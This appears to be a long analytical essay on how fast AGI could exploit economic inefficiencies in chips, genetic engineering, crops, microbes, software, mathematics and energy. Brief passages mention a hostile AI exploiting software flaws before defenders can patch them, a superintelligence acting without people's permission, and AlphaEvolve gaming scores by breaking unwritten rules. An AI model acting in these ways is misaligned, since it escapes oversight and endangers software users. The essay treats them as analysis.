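|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every 4 years at once | Less than a day | 11 days | 6 months |
| Output doubles every 4 years after a 3-year wait | Nothing | Nothing | 10 weeks |
| Phone capacity goes to AI after 6 months | 2 days | 5 weeks | 7 months |

Taking over the chip capacity used for phones gives a larger gain than faster construction at every takeoff length in the table, though construction would eventually give more because its gains keep growing. The figures assume that memory and packaging keep up with the extra processors. Phones use a lot of memory that their makers would no longer need, which makes the assumption less unrealistic for memory, but memory makers would have to convert their lines to HBM and someone would have to package it.

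AI companies are already outbidding phone makers for chip fabrication capacity, which takes money rather than intelligence. Phone chips fell from 26% of TSMC's sales in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, so if AGI arrives a few years from now, there may be little capacity still used for phone chips left to buy.

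## How much could genetic engineering contribute, and how soon?

Genetic engineering is the remaining item on Zoellner's list. A genetically enhanced child needs about twenty years to grow up, but genetic engineering also includes technologies that take much less time. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Technology | What people can do in 2026 | Main obstacles | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
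| Embryo selection and editing | Rank embryos by predicted traits | Weak predictions, few eggs, bans on editing | 20 years or more |
| Gene therapy | Treat some inherited diseases | Reaching the right cells, clinical trials | Often about 10 years |
| Modified crops | Grow plants that resist pests or weedkillers | Approval, public opposition | 10 to 20 years |
| Industrial microbes | Make enzymes and some chemicals | Large-scale production, price | 1 to 5 years |

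### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Embryo selection means testing the DNA of each embryo before choosing one. Thousands of genetic variants affect a trait such as intelligence, each very slightly, so companies add up their estimated effects to get a polygenic score. The average benefit of picking the embryo with the highest score is

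expected gain = selection intensity × accuracy × spread.

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group lies above its average, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and an embryo's true genetic potential. Spread is the standard deviation of genetic potential among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and half of the genetic variance is among siblings, the genetic variance among siblings is about 56, which gives a spread of 7.5 points.

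With ten embryos and perfect prediction, the gain is 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. This matches the simulation result in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points.

| Embryos | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.62 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 7.2 points | 11.5 points |
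| 100 | 5.6 points | 11.7 points | 18.8 points |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos raises the gain by less than two thirds. AI could make the genetic score more accurate by analysing more data, but accuracy can't exceed 1, and a typical IVF cycle produces only about five usable embryos.

### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing genetic scores with intelligence test results. Test results also depend on upbringing and luck, so under the assumptions above even a perfect genetic score would correlate at only about 0.71 with differences between siblings' results. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020) found a correlation of 0.165 in nearly 5,000 pairs of siblings. Dividing by 0.71 gives an accuracy of about 0.23, which corresponds to a gain of 2.7 points with ten embryos.

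The largest gain a company has claimed is much higher. In September 2026 the New York start-up Nucleus Genomics launched a set of models called Vitruvian, which it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the expected gain from using it is about 7 points, half that gap.

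Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.62, so its figures are at least consistent with each other. But the company tested the score on people of European ancestry, using a short verbal and numerical reasoning test, and adjusted the result upwards to correct for the test's unreliability. The 0.165 in the older study has no such adjustment, so the improvement since 2020 is probably smaller than it looks.

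Testing on siblings was the right choice because it excludes differences between families, such as social advantages, which are no help in choosing among one couple's embryos. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) describes a twin study in which these differences accounted for about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits. A score that a company has checked only on unrelated people could therefore look far better than it is.

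Even an accurate score loses much of its value in the clinic, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos could gain about 3 points. When he included the losses of real IVF patients, who often had fewer embryos, the gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. If Nucleus's patients lost a similar proportion, their gain would fall from 7 points to 1 or 2.

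### Services and objections

Nucleus has several competitors. WAER (2026) reports that Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. American law allows all of this, but Britain permits embryo testing only for serious inherited conditions.

Professional bodies are mostly hostile to polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use it because it is unproven. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are more divided.

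The ethical objections would remain even if the predictions were good. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the cost of a full cycle at between $50,000 and $200,000, so rich families could buy their children a biological advantage on top of their social ones. Critics also see ranking future children by intelligence as a commercial form of eugenics. An opinion piece in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that the scores work badly for people whose ancestry is missing from the data, which would widen inequality.

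Companies can reply that parents are choosing among embryos they already have and are still free to buy a better education. This reply is stronger against a ban than against the complaint about misleading advertisements. The dispute matters little for takeoff, because the effect of embryo selection would be small and late even if the companies were right.

### Why the gain comes too late

If one American birth in ten came from IVF, about the highest share Gwern thought possible, and embryo selection raised those children's IQs by 7 points, it would affect about 360,000 children a year. The proportion with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180, adding roughly 1,500 such people a year to the 4,900 already born annually in America. That could matter a great deal to science over a century, but it is far fewer than the 116,000 copies that the first AGI in the earlier example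 could start with.

The children also have to grow up. City News Service reports that in 2025 there were hundreds of children worldwide from this kind of screening, and that the oldest known were just over five. They will reach 20 around 2040, and any who become researchers will need several more years of training. Selection that starts when AGI arrives would therefore contribute nothing to a takeoff shorter than about two decades.

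Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They thought the effects could be much larger if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the process, fitting many generations into a few years. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this could raise a trait by several standard deviations. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. Conception, a start-up that Altman has backed, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells.

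Editing an embryo's DNA would also avoid the shortage of eggs. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Editing for intelligence is much harder than editing one gene, because each change would add very little, any change could damage the cell, and the variants used in polygenic scores are often only near the ones that affect intelligence.

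An AGI might solve these laboratory problems quickly, but the children would still take years to grow up. So embryo selection and editing might pass the size test in the long run but still fail on lead time. They also do poorly on the feedback test, because they enhance people, which benefits AI only if those people work on it. If people removed this inefficiency early and takeoff came late enough, enhanced people could begin takeoff slightly less far behind the AI.

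### Gene therapy for living people

Treating adults would avoid the twenty-year wait. Casgevy, which regulators first approved in 2023, edits the blood-forming cells of people with sickle cell disease and has a US list price of $2.2 million. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a therapy that corrected his rare mutation. Researchers had designed and made the therapy for him in about six months.

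That case suggests there is slack in medicine, since the regulator cooperated and skilled design work took up much of the time. AI could do more of that work. However, the therapy had to reach only the liver, one of the easiest organs to treat, and the baby's life was in danger. A treatment for a common disease needs years of trials on many patients, because a rare side effect could harm more people than the disease does.

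LessWrong writers GeneSmith and kman proposed a more ambitious use in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). A doctor would have to deliver an editing tool to a large share of the brain's cells and make hundreds of changes in each. Some of the variants may act mainly while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult might do little. If the idea worked, it would be the fastest genetic way to raise people's intelligence, but safety trials alone would probably take longer than a three-year takeoff.

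Ordinary gene therapy could prevent a great deal of suffering without affecting takeoff. Healthier people produce more, but only a tiny part of what they produce would go into AI.

### Golden Rice

Farmers already grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares, mostly soybeans, maize and cotton that resist weedkillers or insects. The best-known case of delay is Golden Rice. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000, but no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021. Greenpeace and local farmers' groups fought the decision, and in April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit.

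The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice. They calculated that the delay would make economic sense only if the government thought the rice had other costs of at least $199 million a year. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed excessive regulation for most of the lost time.

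The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disagreed, arguing in 2016 that the rice wasn't ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, a much better one followed only in 2005, and early field trials of one variety had disappointing yields. Wesseler and Zilberman based their estimate on the rice being available from the early 2000s, so they probably blamed regulation for some years that plant breeders needed anyway. The formal review in the Philippines took about four years, from 2017 to 2021. Rules also slowed the earlier research, but nobody knows exactly by how much.

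An AGI could have helped the breeders choose better genes in 2000, but it could not have fit more than a few growing seasons into a year or persuaded the court. Even very successful crops would do little to speed up takeoff. Farming makes up roughly 4% of world output, so a 25% increase in its value would add about 1%, equal to four months of growth at 3% a year. Almost none of that gain would contribute to AI, except perhaps by freeing some land for solar farms.

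### Microbes in tanks

Engineered microbes are the fastest case. Companies use them to make detergent enzymes, food ingredients and the raw materials for some plastics. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so a laboratory can change a strain, grow it and measure the result within weeks. Regulation is usually lighter than for crops because the microbes stay in closed tanks.

Skilled work is a large part of the cost. By widely quoted estimates, it took about 150 person-years to develop yeast that makes an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin, and 575 person-years to develop bacteria that make propanediol, which DuPont uses in carpet fibre. At 2,000 hours to the person-year, 116,000 copies of an AGI could do the same amount of work in less than three hours for the yeast and about ten for the bacteria. Much of the original work was at the laboratory bench, so the real saving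 would be far smaller. If a strain needs ten rounds of changes and each takes three weeks, development still takes seven months. Automated laboratories could reduce the number of rounds by running many versions at once.

Production comes next. Microbes that thrive in a flask often do badly in a 100,000-litre tank, where oxygen and heat spread unevenly, so engineers have to test them in tanks of increasing size. A new product might reach the market in one or two years if spare tanks are available, or in three to five if the company has to build a factory.

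A successful strain can still lose money. The French drug company Sanofi began making artemisinin with the engineered yeast in 2013, but stopped after the price of artemisinin from sweet wormwood, the plant that produces it naturally, fell too low. An AGI could design a more productive strain, but competition from cheap oil and cheap crops would limit the gain, just as competition from gas and solar power limits the gain from better nuclear reactors.

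*The Bio Revolution* (2020), by the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated that biological technologies, including those in medicine and farming, could add $2–4 trillion a year to the world economy between 2030 and 2040. The upper figure is a little more than one year of world economic growth at 3%, and industrial microbes would supply only part of it.

These microbes are the only kind of genetic engineering discussed here that has a short lead time and for which AI could supply what is missing. But the gains would not directly help to expand AI itself. Microbes could make fuel for gas turbines, but data-centre developers are short of turbines, not gas. They could also make some of the chemicals that chip factories use, which would save money but would not increase chip output unless one of those chemicals was scarce.

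## Which inefficiencies have AI systems exploited first so far?

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems made their clearest gains in computer code, software security and mathematics, none of which is on Zoellner's list. Even in these fields, AI often sped up one step enormously while later steps continued at close to their old pace.

### Getting more from the same chips

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and a way to score the results. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

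AlphaEvolve improved a program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors can't take on more work, so combining jobs better gets more out of the same hardware. Google reported that the new program recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software that trains Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster. That part took up only about 5% of the training time, so total training time fell by 1%. According to *ResearchEVO* (2026), a paper about a similar system, Google also used AlphaEvolve on the layout of its AI chips.

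These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they would barely affect takeoff. In the model used earlier, where quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, having 0.7% more computing power from the first day would shorten a three-year takeoff by about four days.

Anthropic has reported a much larger number from a test it runs whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

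Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. A program can become 52 times faster only if at least 98% of its running time was unnecessary. Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code that trains Gemini, which is probably why AlphaEvolve found so much less to save there. Anthropic's test shows that AI got much better at finding this kind of waste within a year, but it doesn't measure how much waste the big AI companies have left.

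Work that people have neglected may offer more room for improvement. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People at Anthropic presumably already wanted fewer errors, but no one had time to make the fixes.

### Flaws in software

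Mythos Preview also found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing such software. This is the best example so far of the kind of inefficiency nobody has noticed. A model found these existing flaws quickly once it was good enough at reading code.

The count is Anthropic's own, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. One of the tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the first version AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6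 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large in favour of the later one would occur nearly one time in five. Better evidence of progress comes from AISI's other simulated network, which the later version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no previous model had ever completed.

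Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found Claude Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines this argument. It is a reasonable objection to the more alarming predictions, but the ten thousand flaws are still real.

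Anthropic says the bottleneck in defending software has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Somebody has to write each fix, maintainers have to check that it breaks nothing else, and users have to install it. An attacker can skip these steps, so a hostile AI could exploit flaws before defenders could fix them, even if the defenders had an equally good model.

### Open problems in mathematics

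On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

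*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems OpenAI tried. The paper very roughly estimates the cost of a result at $100 to $1,000, counting only successful attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much, the true cost per result was about eleven times as high, or $1,000 to $11,000.

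About 42% of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised fourteen more (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). Even a Lean proof can mislead if it proves a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched.

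OpenAI also chose the problems itself. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that most evidence of this kind comes from uncontrolled demonstrations, in which companies announce their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore ran a controlled test for the research group Epoch AI. Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed or made popular by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From 652 still open, he selected 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each made one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours.

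GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. At that rate a solution costs about $10,000. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to 5, and the computation for all the attempts cost over $220,000.

One of the five is a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a set of *n* powers of two like this one, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where the largest number was only 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not keep falling towards zero, but Astra proved that it can. The cheapest run that solved the problem cost $405, which was over the limit, so it didn't count towards the official score.

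The official score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test is already a poor guide to what AI can do. All 68 problems in the test were open in August, but its web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release.

Some of this progress looks like AI exploiting an overhang. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in another paper from Astra drew on ideas in the recent literature without properly citing them. The published literature contains far more combinations of ideas than mathematicians have had time to try, and an AI can try a great many. But overlooked combinations can't explain all of the progress. Bloom considers a few of the problems AI has solved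 famous, and numerous papers had already been written about them.

People have been much slower to learn from the proofs. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they thought the 166-page proof was correct but could learn very little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

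Few of these theorems are likely to improve AI itself. A possible exception is the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI claimed on 26 October. The hypothesis proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, faster algorithms may exist for many tasks, but nobody knows yet whether they would be fast enough to use.

### Where the gains shrink

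The best evidence on how gains shrink comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows each kind of output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for a project's other developers to accept changes.

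| Output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. The figure for releases leaves out the most autonomous tools because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those tools, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

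Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. Suppose that the two count equally, and that human effort stays the same while the amount of code rises by a factor of X. Then the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

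(½ × X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, while infinitely more code raises it by 26%. Once code is plentiful, nearly all further progress has to come from speeding up the work humans still do or handing it to AI.

The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. In four large app stores, the number of new apps went up overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which.

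The study covers very little of the software that companies write for themselves, which includes the code AI companies use to train their models. That code doesn't need customers, but it does need review, and Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of its code. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

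Most businesses have changed much less than software developers have. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. In a 2026 survey by the consulting company McKinsey, 37% of firms said AI had affected their profits at all, the same share as the year before. McKinsey's figure is higher than the Census figure because McKinsey surveys many large companies, while most of the firms in the Census figure are small. McKinsey also relies on what managers say, and few of them can know what their profits would have been without AI.

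### What decides the order

One explanation is that gains come first where the work is digital, the results are easy to check, and nobody has to give permission. The table applies this explanation to the cases so far.

| Work | Digital | Cheap to check | Permission needed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Yes | Yes | No | 52 times faster in Anthropic's test |
| Finding software flaws | Yes | Mostly | No | Over 10,000 within weeks |
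| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes, in Lean | No | 372 groups of results in one release |
| Fixing software flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes, from maintainers and users | Slower than finding them |
| Releasing useful software | Yes | No | Often, from reviewers | 30% more releases, no more use |
| Raising a company's profits | Partly | No | Yes, from managers | Any effect at 37% of firms |

The explanation fits, and the software cases help to separate its parts by showing that being digital isn't enough. Writing and releasing software are both digital, but a computer can test code in seconds, while it may take months to learn whether anybody wants the product. Finding and fixing flaws are also both digital, but they differ mainly in how many people have to agree.

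A check that is easy to run can still take a lot of work to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to state mathematical problems for AlphaEvolve and reward the right answers. Before that, the system tended to find solutions that scored well but broke rules nobody had written down.

Easy checking also matters during training. Models learn partly by attempting tasks and being rewarded for correct answers, which is easiest to arrange when a computer can check the answers. AI may therefore be ahead in code and mathematics because it had more practice there, rather than because those fields had more inefficiency to exploit. If so, the order could change as soon as developers find a good way to train models on other work.

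The record is also biased toward gains that are easy to check, because they are easier to measure. If AI helped a thousand managers make slightly better decisions, that might be worth more than a faster training program, but nobody could prove it. The companies with the best models also tried them on their own code first, because they owned it and had engineers who understood it.

If this explanation is right, chip design should improve a lot before construction or drug trials do, because engineers can test much of a design in simulation and the company that owns it can decide to use it. Large gains in building power plants before chip design improves much would count against the explanation.

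### Why nuclear power isn't first

A new reactor does badly on all three conditions. It is hard to check, for example, because its owner can't be sure how well it works until it has run for some time. Zoning changes depend almost entirely on permission. Genetic engineering is more mixed, because changes to microbes can be tested quickly, unlike changes to embryos.

So far, AI has mostly removed waste where few people had looked, or where the work was too tedious to be worth a person's time. The obvious inefficiencies on Zoellner's list, by contrast, rarely persist for lack of good ideas.

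This supports part of the everything overhang idea, since AI found a lot of inefficiency and, in security and mathematics, exploited it quickly. There is much less evidence that this made AI improve faster. More efficient computing directly helps AI development, but the measured gains at Google were about 1%. The security flaws and theorems are more impressive, but hardly any of them have helped anyone build better AI.

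### Would a superintelligence follow the same order?

Today's AI systems do best when people have already defined what counts as success. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

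AI systems may already be less dependent on having a clear target. On the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, where even the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but errors in judging are unlikely to account for all of such a large rise.

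A superintelligence might predict the results of a new product or factory well enough to need far fewer trials. Work that is hard to check today would then become easy to check, and the gap between writing software and releasing something useful could close. A superintelligence might also be much better at getting permission, or at doing without it. We can't judge how much better from the record of 2025 and 2026, because AI systems then mostly worked on tasks that didn't require anyone's consent.

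The adoption figures are also a weak guide, because they describe how fast people reorganise their companies around new tools, many of which were less than two years old. An AGI that could do nearly every job in a company could start a new one instead of waiting for managers to change an existing one, although it would still need customers.

The need for physical work is the condition that intelligence alone is least likely to change. A superintelligence that persuaded every regulator on its first day could exploit the inefficiencies in nuclear power much sooner, but it would still have to wait for reactor vessels to be built.

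## What could keep a superintelligence from exploiting the rest?

Four obstacles could stop a superintelligence from quickly exploiting the inefficiencies that today's AI has not exploited. A process may contain a slow step that intelligence doesn't speed up. Building and testing things takes time. Some people gain from an inefficiency and will defend it. Some apparent waste protects something people value.

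### Speeding up one step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The limit applies to any process whose steps have to follow one another. If a fraction s of the time goes to steps that become k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k].

If AI speeds up only the tasks that take up a share s of a project's time, the whole project can't become more than 1 ÷ (1 − s) times faster, however fast those tasks become. If design takes 20% of the time, instant design makes the project only 1.25 times faster. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up tasks that take up at least 90% of the time.

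In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about whole economies, that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, quote this line in a 2023 essay and imagine research that consists of summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI does only the summarising, people still have to move the fluids before anyone can write the next paper.

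Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such steps weak links and calculate how much they matter. Suppose that AI does some tasks infinitely well and that the supply of everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when one task is a poor replacement for another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as Amdahl's, with shares of cost instead of time. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level.

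| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, which implies that infinitely good AI in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely. The formula also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by more.

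The two economists also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks, because growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last of these weak links.

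These forecasts rely on an estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Jones and Tonetti also assume that AI will behave much like earlier machines. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

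Two other models reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the hardest tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth explodes even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because automated tasks produce data that never wears out and helps AI take over more tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep working no matter how much computing power there is, as long as there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do. The models don't establish whether such a task exists.

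The best reply to Amdahl is that AI might redesign the process so that the slow step disappears. Amdahl's limit applies only while the amount of slow work stays the same. Suppose a ten-month project consists of two months of design and four prototypes that take two months each to build and test. Instant design cuts the project to eight months. If the design is also good enough to need only one prototype, the project takes two months, which is five times faster. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the gains from automation depend on how a company arranges its tasks, because it costs the company something each time work passes from a machine back to a person.

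But redesign can be slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor, which took about four decades. An AGI could have planned the new factories within hours, but people would still have had to build them.

### Building and testing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects enormous gains from AI but thinks the physical world will limit their speed. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He still predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up requires AI to remove at least 90% of the time biology now takes. Amodei thinks such limits will hold AI back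 at first, but that it will gradually find ways around them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to learn from experience how to use it, and must do so cautiously where mistakes can kill.

Money can remove much of this delay in some cases, such as testing self-driving cars. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. To be 95% sure that its cars are safer than average, a company needs about 240 million miles without a death. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would take more than six years, but 100,000 cars would take 24 days. The company could therefore shorten the testing by buying more cars, if the public accepted 100,000 cars not yet shown to be safe. Money helps much less when each test depends on the result of the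 one before, as in developing a new chip process.

People who argue about physical delay rarely calculate how long any particular technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more such calculations, in which researchers would choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AIs, and estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it. Epoch AI cites precedents such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. It admits that it picked successful examples, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures.

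Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt to do this with explicit assumptions about AI, by Damon Binder, a physicist who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year using existing technology. Robots would be cheap enough to multiply quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

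In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how fast the energy supply could grow with better technology. An energy system can't double faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one like it. Today's solar farms take about a year to produce that much, largely because their makers design them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's design needs to last only one year, so it uses far less material. It would produce enough energy to build another like it, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, in about ten days.

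Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to process the materials, and calculates that the system could double every 16 days. Even if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of delay, doubling would take no more than about a month.

Fourteen doublings from 1 gigawatt would produce about 16 terawatts, not far below the world's current rate of energy use. At 16 days per doubling, this would take seven and a half months. Known reserves contain enough raw materials for this, though iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts.

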